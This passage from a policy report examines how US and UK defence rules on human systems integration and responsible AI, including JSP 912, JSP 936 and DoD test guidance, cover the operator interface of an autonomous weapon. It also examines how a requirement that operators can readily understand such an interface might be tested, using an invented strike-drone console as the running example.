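However, Section 902 probably did not create the duty. The U.S. Code cites the section's item 25 as an amendment to an unrelated statute on business systems, so the section appears to be a long list of corrections. The Department of Defense's *FY11 DoD HSI Management Plan*, written years earlier, already relied on "Section 231, Responsibility for HSI", from the defence act for fiscal year 2008. Congress was most likely updating the official's title in 2019, after splitting the old acquisition office in two.

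The quoted law requires the under secretary for acquisition to coordinate and manage human systems integration (HSI), but it doesn't specify what a program must do or what operators must be able to achieve. The under secretary could therefore comply by coordinating HSI across the department, even if a weapon's console had an unusable screen. The department's list of issuances assigns the HSI policy, Instruction 5000.95, to a different official, the under secretary for research and engineering. The two offices can cooperate, but it isn't obvious which one should receive a complaint about a particular weapon.

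### Where the requirements give way

Instruction 5000.95 has its own loophole, the phrase "appropriate to the system's acquisition pathway". Since 2020 the department has had several pathways, each with its own instruction, so that a program buying software does not have to follow procedures written for an aircraft carrier. Some flexibility is right, but the fast pathways suit small drones and loitering munitions, the weapons most likely to become autonomous.

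Rapid prototyping, part of what the department calls the middle tier of acquisition, aims for a working prototype within five years. Directive 5000.01, the department's top-level acquisition policy, requires HSI planning to begin early, but the law that created the middle tier exempted its programs from the directive except where middle-tier guidance says otherwise. Instruction 5000.95 still applies, but a program manager can argue that a short plan is appropriate for a prototype. This is reasonable if the system remains a prototype, but if the service then buys three hundred, the short plan may be the only HSI planning ever done for the operators.

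Urgent purchases leave even less room to change the design. They are supposed to deliver within two years, often by buying something that already exists. For example, a commander might ask for the six munitions and their console during a war, and a company might have a product ready that it built for another customer. The company has already allocated the functions and designed the screen, and changing either would take months that the commander doesn't have. The program can still run a task analysis, but its findings will mostly lead to training and operating limits, such as a rule against launching more than two munitions at once. Such a rule is useful, but it is far easier to break than a limit in the software.

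The planning provisions attach no penalty to a poor plan on any pathway. If an HSI specialist reports that operators fail to notice a third of the wrong targets, the program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, can accept the risk and proceed. The service's leaders could refuse to approve the plan, but they want the weapon too. Because MIL-STD-882E gives the users' representative a say over the worst safety risks, the specialist may have the best chance of being heard by describing a bad display as a hazard.

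### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

Recent reforms left the HSI instruction unchanged but altered much of the acquisition system around it. Under the Acquisition Transformation Strategy of 2025, the department began to replace its program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", who oversee groups of related programs. Ratanaphruks describes the purpose as delivering capabilities faster. According to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new joint process replaced the old requirements process on 15 January 2026, and the general instruction on acquisition pathways was revised on 8 April.

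The change to requirements may matter most for HSI. The old process was slow and, in Ratanaphruks's account, tended to treat human factors as paperwork for occasional review meetings, but its standard format included an HSI paragraph that somebody had to fill in. That obligation ended when the department retired the process. A service can still write strong requirements for operators, and Instruction 5000.95 still directs it to include metrics, but more now depends on whether drafters remember to address HSI.

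Defenders of the faster pathways would have a serious argument that the paragraph did little good anyway. A long program fixes its requirements early, builds for years and shows users the result when changes are expensive. A fast program can test a rough version with soldiers within months and fix the problems they run into. Ratanaphruks cites DCGS-A, an Army intelligence system so awkward that users preferred commercial alternatives. A later shift to modern development methods and a more software-minded vendor dealt with much of the problem.

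The Army also involves soldiers systematically, through what it calls soldier-centred agile development. It holds sessions with them throughout the work, so the next version can be changed to address their difficulties. The Army used this method to modernise AFATDS, its software for directing artillery. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, the senior human factors engineer on that effort, explained in the department's announcement about readiness levels that a simpler system leaves soldiers with less to remember about its buttons and more attention for the job.

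Ratanaphruks tried to measure whether programs on the fast pathways do better, using public sources to score ten programs on five dimensions. Four covered how the program bought and developed its software, and the fifth covered results, such as test findings and users' complaints. The top three programs all used newer pathways and flexible contracts, and programs that scored higher on the first four dimensions tended to have better results.

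This evidence is useful but supports only a modest conclusion. The overall score includes the type of pathway, so newer pathways were bound to score somewhat better. The comparison with results avoids that problem but rests on ten cases. Older programs have also had more time to accumulate bad reports, as Ratanaphruks acknowledges. Ratanaphruks, who works in strategy consulting for defence contractors, does not claim to show cause and says that new pathways do not guarantee good outcomes. AFATDS scored well on results with fairly traditional contractors, apparently because human factors staff took part throughout. The sample consists largely of command, planning and intelligence software, whose users can usually report a bad screen and try again.

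Early trials still need some of the paperwork that their advocates want to replace. Soldiers who try the console for a morning will quickly find a confusing label or a stop button in the wrong place. But they are unlikely to face six alerts, a jammed link and a lorry with a dish on its roof in the same few seconds unless somebody arranges it. Organisers can use the task and error analyses to decide which situations to arrange. These analyses can be short. For the console, two pages listing the ten worst situations would help the operator more than a thick management plan, provided that the contract required the company to run the trials and report how many strikes the operators failed to stop.

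## What do UK defence standards require, and do they cover autonomy?

The UK splits the subject between three main documents. JSP 912 directs Ministry of Defence staff to carry out human factors integration (HFI), the UK equivalent of HSI. It mentions automation and autonomy once each, both in passing. Def Stan 00-251 provides human factors requirements for contracts with companies. JSP 936 covers artificial intelligence, and its wording is the closest of the three to the US requirement for an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

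### Rules for staff and rules for suppliers

A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rule book for Ministry of Defence staff, with orders in Part 1 and guidance in Part 2. *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 1* (version 2.0, 2021) requires human factors integration (HFI) in all acquisition work, including technology demonstrators, upgrades and equipment bought off the shelf. The roles that a system gives to people must allow it to perform as required "under all predicted conditions of use". For the example console, those conditions would include six simultaneous alerts only if someone had predicted them.

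The directive also requires suppliers' HFI work to be "contracted against" Def Stan 00-251. As in the US, only a contract binds the company. But a UK project that left the standard out of the contract would breach the ministry's policy, whereas a US program office largely decides for itself whether to cite a human factors standard.

The accompanying guidance, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 2* (2024), describes five HFI domains, compared with seven in the US. Its personnel domain covers both how many people a system needs and what they must be able to do, and its human factors engineering domain includes living conditions. The organisational and social domain, which covers structures and ways of working, has no counterpart in the US list. For a weapon console, this domain could include whether a junior operator feels free to stop an attack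 that a commander expects.

The guidance is version 3.0, from March 2024, and its reference list gives the same version and date for a new Part 1. The Ministry of Defence is supposed to review JSP 912 every two years, but its web page, *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), showed nothing newer in April 2026.

The latest edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* is Issue 2, a 90-page document dated 14 December 2021. One standards catalogue still listed it as current in December 2025, but another still marks parts of the 2016 edition as the most current, so a careful buyer would put the issue number in the contract.

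According to a timeline by INCOSE (2016), the systems engineering society, the standard descends from Def Stan 00-25, which reached its second issue in 1992 and was restructured by the Ministry of Defence in 2004. Def Stan 00-250 replaced it in 2008, according to the ministry's *Human Factors for Designers of Systems Part 3 Technical Guidance* (2008), and Def Stan 00-251 followed in February 2016.

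The older standards served partly as textbooks. One part of Def Stan 00-250, from the Ministry of Defence (2008), had chapters on techniques for assessing mental workload, situation awareness and human reliability. The ministry now keeps much of the detailed technical advice in separate guides in an online HFI management system. Def Stan 00-251 is mainly a contracting tool, so it is closer to a process standard with template requirements than to MIL-STD-1472.

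### Process, user and system requirements

Def Stan 00-251 contains three sets of requirements. In the 2016 edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 0* applies them to every UK defence acquisition contract with a human element in the wider system, whatever the contract's size or length. The parties to a contract can still agree to adapt how, and how far, the supplier demonstrates compliance.

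The Ministry of Defence explains in JSP 912 where each set belongs. The right-hand column below applies them to the console, in invented wording.

| Set | Purpose | Where it goes | Possible wording for the console |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requirements | Describe what people need in order to contribute to the military capability | User requirements document, owned by the front-line command | Operators can prevent attacks on the wrong vehicles |
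| System requirements | Describe the characteristics that the equipment and its crew must have | System requirements document, which the project team manages | With two countdowns running, trained operators shall stop at least 90% of attacks on the wrong vehicles |
| Process requirements | Describe the HFI work that the supplier must do | Statement of requirement in the contract | The supplier shall test each version of the alert screen with serving operators |

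The Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 3* (2016) calls the standard's user and system requirements "generic candidate requirements" that a project may use in full, tailor, supplement or replace. According to JSP 912, the system requirements will not be specific or measurable until the project team has reviewed them against the needs of a particular system. The project would therefore have to set the 90% figure in the table, just as a US program has to choose its own metrics.

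A project has less freedom to change the process requirements, which cover how the supplier works, than the system requirements, which cover what the console does. It must justify leaving out any process requirement, and it needs the agreement of the ministry's HFI Policy Team to depart from one. It can replace a generic system requirement with a better or weaker one of its own, as long as stakeholders agree on the tailoring.

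### From a user need to an acceptance test

The invented requirement about wrong vehicles would start with the front-line command that wants the munitions. Its HFI Focus, usually the officer developing the capability in a part-time role, makes sure that the user requirements cover people adequately. The HFI Focus also contributes to the concept of employment, which describes how the command expects to use the weapon, and should point out conflicts between the two documents. For example, the concept might have the munitions flying in groups of six while the requirements are written for one alert at a time. Such a conflict costs least to fix at this stage.

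A second HFI Focus, in the project team, then leads an early human factors analysis, which every project must do in some form. This is usually a workshop that draws on accidents, near misses and complaints from similar equipment. The team also writes a description of the future operators, including their abilities, training and career paths.

Next comes the system requirement. JSP 912 calls for five attributes, which for the console might be:

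- an owner, such as the project's requirements manager
- a threshold and an objective, here 90% as the minimum and 98% as the aim
- a priority, including whether the project may trade the requirement against something else
- any tailoring of the generic wording
- a proposed way to demonstrate compliance, such as a simulator trial with serving operators.

The threshold depends on the software as well as the operator. The Ministry of Defence notes that when a performance requirement combines technology and people, someone has to work out the human share. Suppose the weapon is allowed at most one wrong strike per 100 alerts. If the software mislabels ten vehicles in 100, operators must stop nine of those ten attacks, or 90%. If it mislabels 20, they must stop 19, or 95%. A supplier whose classifier falls short therefore makes the operator's job harder, even if the interface hasn't changed.

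Bidders must submit an HFI plan and state whether they comply with each process and system requirement. The project team can ask the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), or another independent body, to check whether the claims are achievable. This check is especially useful for an off-the-shelf console, because the team may be able to test the console itself before choosing it.

During design, a working group of users, engineers and specialists in safety and training follows the supplier's progress. Representative users should try out models and prototypes. The group tracks unresolved problems in a register, and the project team must make sure stakeholders are content before anyone closes a risk or issue.

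The supplier normally runs the acceptance tests, and the ministry watches closely. The HFI Focus in the project team checks beforehand that the tests will produce the right evidence, observes them, and then judges whether the supplier's report is fair. The supplier records the evidence against each requirement in a matrix.

If operators on the console stopped only 84% of the wrong attacks, the supplier would have to quantify the shortfall and justify it to the HFI stakeholders. The matter would then go to two working groups, one on requirements and one on the capability as a whole. The design is largely frozen by this stage, so although the groups could insist on changing it, limiting simultaneous launches or adding a week of training would be much quicker. They could also lower the threshold. The HFI Focus advises on whether the weapon is acceptable but cannot veto it.

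The UK path is clearer than the US one because a single publication covers the requirement from the first statement of need to feedback from service. As in the US, its weak point is that the people who want the weapon choose the required number at the start and later decide what to do about a failure.

### What JSP 912 contains on automation

Version 2.0 of Part 1 does not mention automation, autonomy or AI. Part 2 does not mention AI either, and it uses "automation" and "autonomy" only once each. "Automation" appears in an example of how the domains affect each other, in which a higher level of automation may change the number of staff required. "Autonomy" appears in a list of analyses that a supplier might perform, where the entry on allocating functions reads "human-human and human-machine/autonomy". The guidance also mentions "so-called uninhabited systems", to point out that people still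 operate, maintain and support them.

These standards do not require a project to treat a weapon that selects its own targets differently from other equipment. The Ministry of Defence describes the system requirements in Def Stan 00-251 as suitable for all types of project and all domains, so any requirement specific to such a weapon is likely to come from the project itself.

Defenders of this approach could argue that JSP 912 is risk-based, so a competent analysis of the console would find its dangers without a chapter on autonomy. The process does include the right tools, such as task analysis, workload modelling and the study of human error.

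But a risk-based method finds only the risks that somebody thinks of. The guidance suggests that teams start the analysis by asking of each domain, "are there concerns relating to this domain?" An experienced analyst might reply that the munitions strike when the operator does nothing and that a jammed link would make the stop control useless, but a desk officer with basic HFI training might miss both concerns. The ministry could add a page of questions about weapons that act unprompted at very little cost.

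### What JSP 936 adds

The gap is smaller for weapons that use AI. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence Part 1* (November 2024) applies to any defence project whose requirements lead to the use of AI. In *Defence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2025) called it the ministry's principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI and confirmed that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards.

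JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. Its definition of an autonomous system is not limited to weapons. It covers systems that can choose between several courses of action to reach a goal that people have set, "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". The console meets this definition, as it does the US one, even though the operator has a stop control.

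The two countries could still classify some weapons differently. JSP 936 contrasts autonomous systems with automated ones, which perform only pre-programmed actions. A ship's gun that follows fixed rules to fire at any fast-approaching object is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 if it selects and engages targets by itself, but it could count as automated under the UK wording.

#### Human involvement

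UK policy is based on "meaningful human control", which the Ministry of Defence aims to achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936 requires this involvement throughout the life of the AI, and human control must cover both the operation and the effects of an autonomous system. Staff must take into account that higher levels of autonomy usually leave people fewer decisions to make while the system is running.

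The policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The ministry does not keep a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that people can modify the system, or the larger set of systems around it, until there is enough human control.

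The ministry could meet this test by requiring approval for each strike, lengthening the countdown, limiting the munitions to two alerts at a time, or confining them to an area where a commander has already confirmed that there are no civilians. Only some of these changes involve the operator's screen, so a project could argue that meaningful control lies mostly in the planning. A US program can make a similar argument about "appropriate levels of human judgment".

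The arguments for and against "context-appropriate" are much the same as for the US wording. But the UK phrase has the advantage of being attached to "meaningful human control" over effects, which lets a critic ask whether a particular operator could really have changed the outcome. For example, an operator with three seconds for each decision probably could not have changed it.

#### Understanding

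JSP 936 has five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The understanding principle is the closest to an interface requirement. AI-enabled systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and the mechanisms that make this possible must be an explicit part of the design. The responsibility principle also requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised".

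The UK principle covers the AI's "outputs", while the US requirement covers only feedback on "system status". The label "radar vehicle" is an output, so under the UK principle the relevant people must understand it, presumably including how often it is wrong.

Another provision would help the operator to question the label. When AI in a digital system advises an operator, the Ministry of Defence says staff should identify alternative sources of information, and where they come from, to see how much the AI may influence the decision. On the console, the live camera picture is one such source. If the only other information on the screen came from the same classifier, this exercise would show that the operator had nothing to check the label against. The provision is a recommendation, and it appears under digital systems rather than robotic ones, but the ministry says the line between them is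 blurred.

JSP 936 also requires the ministry, when it buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system, to identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for and to test where the AI's performance drops. Differences caused by an enemy deserve particular attention. For example, a classifier that worked well on civilian survey flights might fail to recognise vehicles under netting. Designers could use the test results to create the on-screen warnings that MIL-STD-1472 does not clearly require.

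#### Training and approval

Each of the ministry's top-level organisations has a nominated person responsible for ensuring that everyone who works with AI is suitably qualified and experienced for both the role and the kind of AI. That person must consult the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer about training. JSP 936 also has a section on human/AI teams, which covers human-centred design and the implications for staffing and training.

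According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ethical principles. For AI components with a risk of "major" or above, a project should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level of the AI governance chain. That choice is worth questioning for the console, because a simple sensor that detects radar emissions might find radar vehicles more reliably than an image classifier, and its behaviour would be easier to explain to an operator.

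JSP 936 lists JSP 912 as a related publication, but its section on associated standards gives more prominence to two safety standards, Def Stan 00-055 on programmable elements and Def Stan 00-056 on safety management. Directive 3000.09 has a similar bias towards safety. A UK project still has to follow JSP 912, because it covers all acquisition.

The ministry admits that its practice does not yet meet JSP 936. The cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. If compliance is impossible for a particular use of AI, the team can tailor the requirements but must assess and manage the additional risk.

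Two months before the directive was published, the senior officers were at an early stage and still working out how to fit the new checks into their existing reporting, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). A July 2025 copy of *Supporting Resources*, a page from an AI ethics tool made with Dstl, noted that Part 2 was not available to the public. Practical problems remained when Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) reviewed the challenges of implementing the directive's requirements.

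### The House of Lords committee

In December 2023, before JSP 936 came out, a House of Lords committee found in *Proceed with Caution* that the government had fallen short of its aim to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. The committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapon systems and to ensure human control at all stages of a system's life.

In its February 2024 response, the government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons and continued to support context-appropriate human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still refers readers to that response.

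JSP 936 later gave the ministry a description of autonomous systems in general, but this only partly addresses the committee's concern. In the US, some weapons that meet the definition of an autonomous weapon need senior review. The UK government had reason to worry that a narrow definition would become outdated or leave something out, but without any definition of an autonomous weapon, it is harder to say which UK weapons should get extra scrutiny or to show that one has escaped it.

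### Who checks HFI, and what can a project waive?

The project team leader has the main responsibility for HFI. Outside the project, the main check is the HFI Policy Team in Defence Equipment and Support, the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation. The team agrees any tailoring of the HFI process and is supposed to provide assurance that projects apply it properly. Yet in the same paragraph of JSP 912, the ministry states that the team "is not resourced to assist beyond an initial consultation". The team's main job is to manage policy, standards and guidance.

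A project can get more help from another internal team, Dstl or contractors, but this support is not an independent inspection. The project team's HFI Focus needs only an "awareness" level of competence, although the ministry prefers someone more experienced. If the HFI Focus lacks the recommended professional membership, the team leader must appoint someone qualified to support them.

Projects have two main approval points. At the outline business case, officials agree on the preferred option and set limits on performance, cost and time. The HFI work should be far enough along by then to reveal any human factors problem that could seriously threaten the project. At the full business case, officials decide whether to invest, before the ministry awards the main contract. This stage needs enough HFI work to support mature requirements.

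The ministry measures progress with system readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9 like the US human readiness scale. HFI is one of nine subjects that a project assesses at each level. At level 5, for example, the specification should have "clear human performance targets", and at level 7 the project should demonstrate a representative prototype in a realistic simulation. The evidence supports decisions at the approval points. But the HFI levels come from what JSP 912 calls "a simple self-assessment tool", and the guidance sets no minimum HFI level for approval, so a project with a weak score could still be approved.

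A project can waive a good deal, though not everything:

- Every project must have an HFI plan and an early human factors analysis, whose depth depends on the project's size and risk.
- Most other core activities are compulsory, but the project can tailor their detail. Very few can disappear completely.
- The HFI Policy Team must agree to departures from the process requirements.
- The working groups can trade system requirements against each other, provided that they understand the effect on people.
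- After the contract award, the supplier and project team can tailor further, with the final decision left to the ministry.

Some of this flexibility is sensible. The Ministry of Defence warns that over-specifying HFI work produces "valueless reports rather than the completion of useful analysis". A small purchase of drones needs less paperwork than a submarine, and reducing the planning documents required can give suppliers more time to observe operators.

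JSP 912 still requires HFI for off-the-shelf weapons, including identifying risks in the design and any modifications needed to make the weapon fit for military use. But its guidance is to keep modifications to a minimum, because they add cost and risk. If an operator had to go through two menus to reach a weapon console's stop control, the project team would have to argue for changing it against that guidance.

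The time available for human factors work is also shrinking. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (CSIS, 2026) reports that since April 2026 the ministry has sent software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment through a three-month fast-track process. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months is enough for a workshop, a description of the operators and a trial of a finished console, but it leaves little time to repeat the trial if operators fail it, unless the project did the human factors work before entering the fast track.

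### Is there a UK equivalent of the US interface requirement?

JSP 912 has no rule that matches the US interface requirement. The principles in JSP 936 come close, at least for weapons that use AI.

| US interface requirement | Closest wording in JSP 936 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Readily understandable to trained operators | "Appropriately understood by relevant individuals", through mechanisms in the design | The UK principle covers the AI's outputs but does not name operators |
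| Transparent feedback on system status | The same principle | The UK principle does not mention status separately |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | "Clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | The UK principle covers control in general and names no particular function |

The UK principles are broader than the US requirement. "Relevant individuals" can include commanders, whom the US requirement leaves out. But a project team might also claim that the relevant individuals are its engineers, who understand the classifier very well. The US requirement rules out that claim because it uses the word "operators".

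The UK and US rules also differ in scope. JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures or proposes courses of action, even when it is not part of a weapon. It could therefore cover target-ranking software that the US directive may leave out. But the US requirement applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI. For a British missile with a simple seeker and no AI, human factors requirements would have to come from JSP 912 and Def Stan 00-251.

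The US and the UK could each borrow from the other. The US demands are more concrete but are not connected to a human factors standard. The UK orders its staff to put such a standard into contracts, but leaves each project to write much of the wording that protects the operator of an autonomous weapon. A British project team could fix this without new policy, because it may supplement the generic requirements in Def Stan 00-251. It could add the three US demands to its system requirements, name the operator in each one, and set a threshold that the supplier must meet in a trial.

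## How can "readily understandable to trained operators" be tested?

Before a program can test whether an interface is "readily understandable to trained operators," it has to define four things that Directive 3000.09 leaves open: who counts as a trained operator, which facts the operator must get right, how quickly, and how busy the operator is at the time. Once the program has put these in writing, it has a standard that a console can fail to meet. Choosing the measures is harder, because several popular ones record how operators feel about a system, and people can feel comfortable with a system they misunderstand.

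### Statements that a console can fail

A test plan for the example console might contain the following statements, with invented figures.

| Open question | Statement in the test plan |
|---|---|
| Who is a trained operator? | A serving soldier who passed the normal two-week course between one and six months ago and has had no extra coaching |
| Which facts must the operator know? | Which munition will attack next, what happens if the operator does nothing, how much time is left to stop it, and what the munition does if the radio link fails |
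| How accurately? | At least 95% correct answers on each fact separately |
| How quickly? | The stop signal reaches the munition before its 20-second countdown ends |
| Under what workload? | Two countdowns at once, with normal radio traffic, in the last hour of a shift |

A supplier will be tempted to bring its best people to the trial. The HSI testing framework from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central AI office, addresses this. According to the summary in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers should assess training on representative users, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". The gap of one to six months in the table has a similar purpose, because people forget what they learned and few operators in the field have come straight from training.

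Fixing the length of the course in advance also stops the service from quietly adding a week of training when operators fail. The service could still lengthen the course, but it would have to repeat the trial with new operators and report both results. Testers can measure "readily" by recording how much training operators need to reach 95%. If they need 10 hours on one console and 60 on another, the first is more readily understandable, even though operators eventually pass on both.

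The plan scores each fact separately because an average can hide a dangerous gap. If every operator knows the first three facts but only 80% know what happens when the link fails, the average is still 95%.

A program can choose the facts systematically with a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends. In STPA, analysts look for four ways a command can lead to harm: nobody gives it; somebody gives it when they shouldn't; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it lasts too long or not long enough. The console's central problem, that an operator may not press stop, is an example of the first.

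The guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The team found, for example, that the procedures for handing control between person and machine were sometimes ambiguous.

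### Task success and time

The most direct test is to show operators a mixture of right and wrong targets, count how many wrong attacks they stop, and time their responses. The right targets are essential because an operator who presses stop at every alert will prevent every wrong attack without understanding anything on the screen.

Suppose two operators each stop 95% of the wrong attacks, but the first also stops 10% of the correct ones and the second stops 60%. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell targets apart from a general readiness to press the button. It converts each percentage into a z-score, its position on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first:

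d′ = z(wrong attacks stopped) − z(correct attacks stopped)

A score of zero means the operator can't tell right targets from wrong ones. The first operator scores about 2.9 and the second about 1.4. Most of the second operator's apparent success comes from caution. A commander may welcome that caution near a town, but it doesn't show that the display is good.

Success rates can also include correct outcomes from operators who misunderstand the system. For example, an operator might wrongly believe that every attack needs approval and be too slow to give it. If the target is a real radar vehicle, the munition strikes anyway and the test counts a correct outcome. The misunderstanding shows only if the target is wrong or somebody questions the operator.

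Testers should time each response until the munition receives the signal, not just until the operator presses the control. They also have to keep the failures in the data, because averaging only the presses that came in time leaves out the slowest responses and makes the console look faster than it is.

### Questions during a frozen scenario

The best-known way of asking is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. Operators work through a simulated mission that freezes at moments they can't predict. The screens go blank, the operators answer a few questions, and the mission resumes. Testers later compare the answers with what was true at each freeze.

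The questions cover three levels of awareness: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. On the console they might be:

- Perception: which munitions have a countdown running?
- Comprehension: which munition is searching in conditions where its labels are unreliable?
- Projection: what will munition 3 do if you press nothing?

The last question is closest to the directive's example of showing which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. It would identify an operator who is waiting to give approval.

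SAGAT is one of the few methods that measure knowledge directly, but blanking the screen makes it partly a memory test. An operator who glances at the countdown whenever it matters may not remember that it stood at 14 seconds, and does not need to. One alternative leaves the display on and times the answers, since a slow answer suggests that the information is hard to find. Repeated questions can also teach operators what to watch. If testers ask about the radio link at every freeze, operators will start checking it more often than they would in service.

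Guessing inflates the scores, especially on questions with two possible answers. Suppose 14 of 20 operators know whether munition 3 will attack without approval and the other six guess. On average, three of the six will guess right, so the expected score is 85% even though only 70% know the answer. An open question, such as "What happens next?", makes lucky guesses much rarer.

An operator could answer every SAGAT question correctly while the simulation is paused and still be overwhelmed when six countdowns are running. SAGAT therefore works best alongside a test of whether operators stop mistaken attacks in time.

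### Ratings of usability, workload and trust

Questionnaires are cheaper, and testers use them widely. The System Usability Scale asks people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with ten statements, such as that the system is easy to use. Half of the statements are positive and half are negative. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. The average score across many products is about 68.

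The scale is good for comparing two versions of a screen and showing that people dislike one of them, but it does not test whether they understand what the screen tells them. The label "Radar vehicle, 14 seconds" is short and tidy, and operators could give the console a score of 85 while all mistakenly believing that they have 14 seconds to approve the attack. They would not lower the score for this, because they would not know that they had misunderstood the label.

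NASA developed NASA-TLX in the 1980s to measure perceived workload. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Testers either average the six ratings or weight them by asking participants which factor in each of the 15 possible pairs mattered more to the workload.

A high score is a useful warning, but a low one could mean that the operator is comfortable, bored, or unaware of half the alerts. A single rating for an hour's mission can also hide the 20 seconds in which six munitions found vehicles at the same time. Testers would do better to ask for a rating straight after the busy period and compare it with performance during that period.

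The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Porter and Fealing explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (2022) that researchers previously had to infer trust by watching how much people relied on a system. TOAST has nine statements, four about how well users understand the system and five about how well it performs. Its developers checked it with military-affiliated and civilian groups and found that its scores predicted scores on related concepts.

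The name of the "understanding" part could mislead a program office. People who agree that they understand a system's limits are reporting confidence, and the person who is most wrong about the console may also be the most confident. Even if people score high on the part's four statements, the office still needs to ask them when the "radar vehicle" label is likely to be wrong.

More trust is not always better, either, because trust should match the system's performance. The autonomous systems guidebook warns that a missile defence operator with little time may blindly trust the system or refuse to trust it, and neither response involves much judgment. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, examines whether an older and more popular trust questionnaire biases people's answers. It also notes that trust may not perfectly predict whether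 people rely on technology.

So the older method, watching what operators do, is still better for a weapon. If the console's software labels 98% of vehicles correctly in clear weather but only 80% in snow, operators should stop a much larger share of attacks in snow. If they stop about the same share in both, their trust is badly calibrated, even if their answers on the form suggest otherwise.

Operators who say a screen confuses them are probably right, but a report that the screen is clear is weaker evidence and still needs checking.

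### What official guidance asks testers to measure

The department's test guidebook for autonomous systems, issued in September 2025, similarly says that evaluating teams of people and machines takes more than "questionnaire-based surveys of subjective user feedback". That guidebook and the one on AI-enabled systems give advice on developmental testing, which looks for faults while a design can still change.

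The firmer text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing, with typical users in realistic conditions, of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires test agencies to collect data on, among other things:

- usability, including the interface
- how far the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when the system goes beyond its expected performance
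- the user's ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome
- the instructions and resources that users receive.

The second and third items are much closer than "readily understandable" to what the console's operator needs. A screen can be legible and still leave operators unable to predict the next attack. A tester who followed the manual would have to examine whether they can predict it, even if the design met every display rule in section 5.17 of MIL-STD-1472.

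The manual is less precise about speed and workload. It uses "response time" to mean how quickly the system responds to the user and "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, so tests of either could leave the operator out. But the manual elsewhere calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators, which gives a test agency good grounds for measuring the person as well.

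The manual also has a gap in scope, because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would cover the console's image classifier if the classifier had learned from labelled pictures. If the developers had used reinforcement learning to train the six munitions to share out the search, the manual would not cover that behaviour, which could be what operators find hardest to predict.

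The AI office's framework is more specific about methods. It lists 13 concepts, of which these bear most directly on the console:

| Concept | What testers should do | Possible test on the console |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Assess how well users' picture of the system lets them predict its behaviour | Ask what a munition does after a miss |
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what users know about the system's limits | Ask when the "radar vehicle" label is unreliable |
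| Situational awareness | Use measures beyond self-report | Freeze the scenario and ask questions |
| Interpretability | Measure whether information is understandable during realistic spikes in workload | Repeat the questions with several alerts running |
| Trust and reliance | Compare users' trust with the system's performance across conditions | Compare stops in clear weather and in snow |
| Workload | Measure normal and abnormal workload, within safety limits | Run one, two and six countdowns |

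A program that carried out this list in full would learn a great deal about its interface. But the framework advises testers not to commit to measuring situational awareness unless they will have adequate resources. Freezing simulations does take money and staff, but the advice gives a hurried program a reason to skip the measure that comes closest to testing understanding. The framework also says that several concepts still need new survey scales. For two of them, the effect of explanations and the emergence of unplanned behaviour, no ready-made measurements exist.

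For weapons that a person supervises, the autonomous systems guidebook calls for testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond effectively. These checks cover a failing sensor but not a lorry that the software mislabels with high confidence. The trial therefore needs some wrong labels that look exactly like correct ones. The guidebook also calls for tests of the fail-safes for when an expected intervention never comes, but the console has no such fail-safe.

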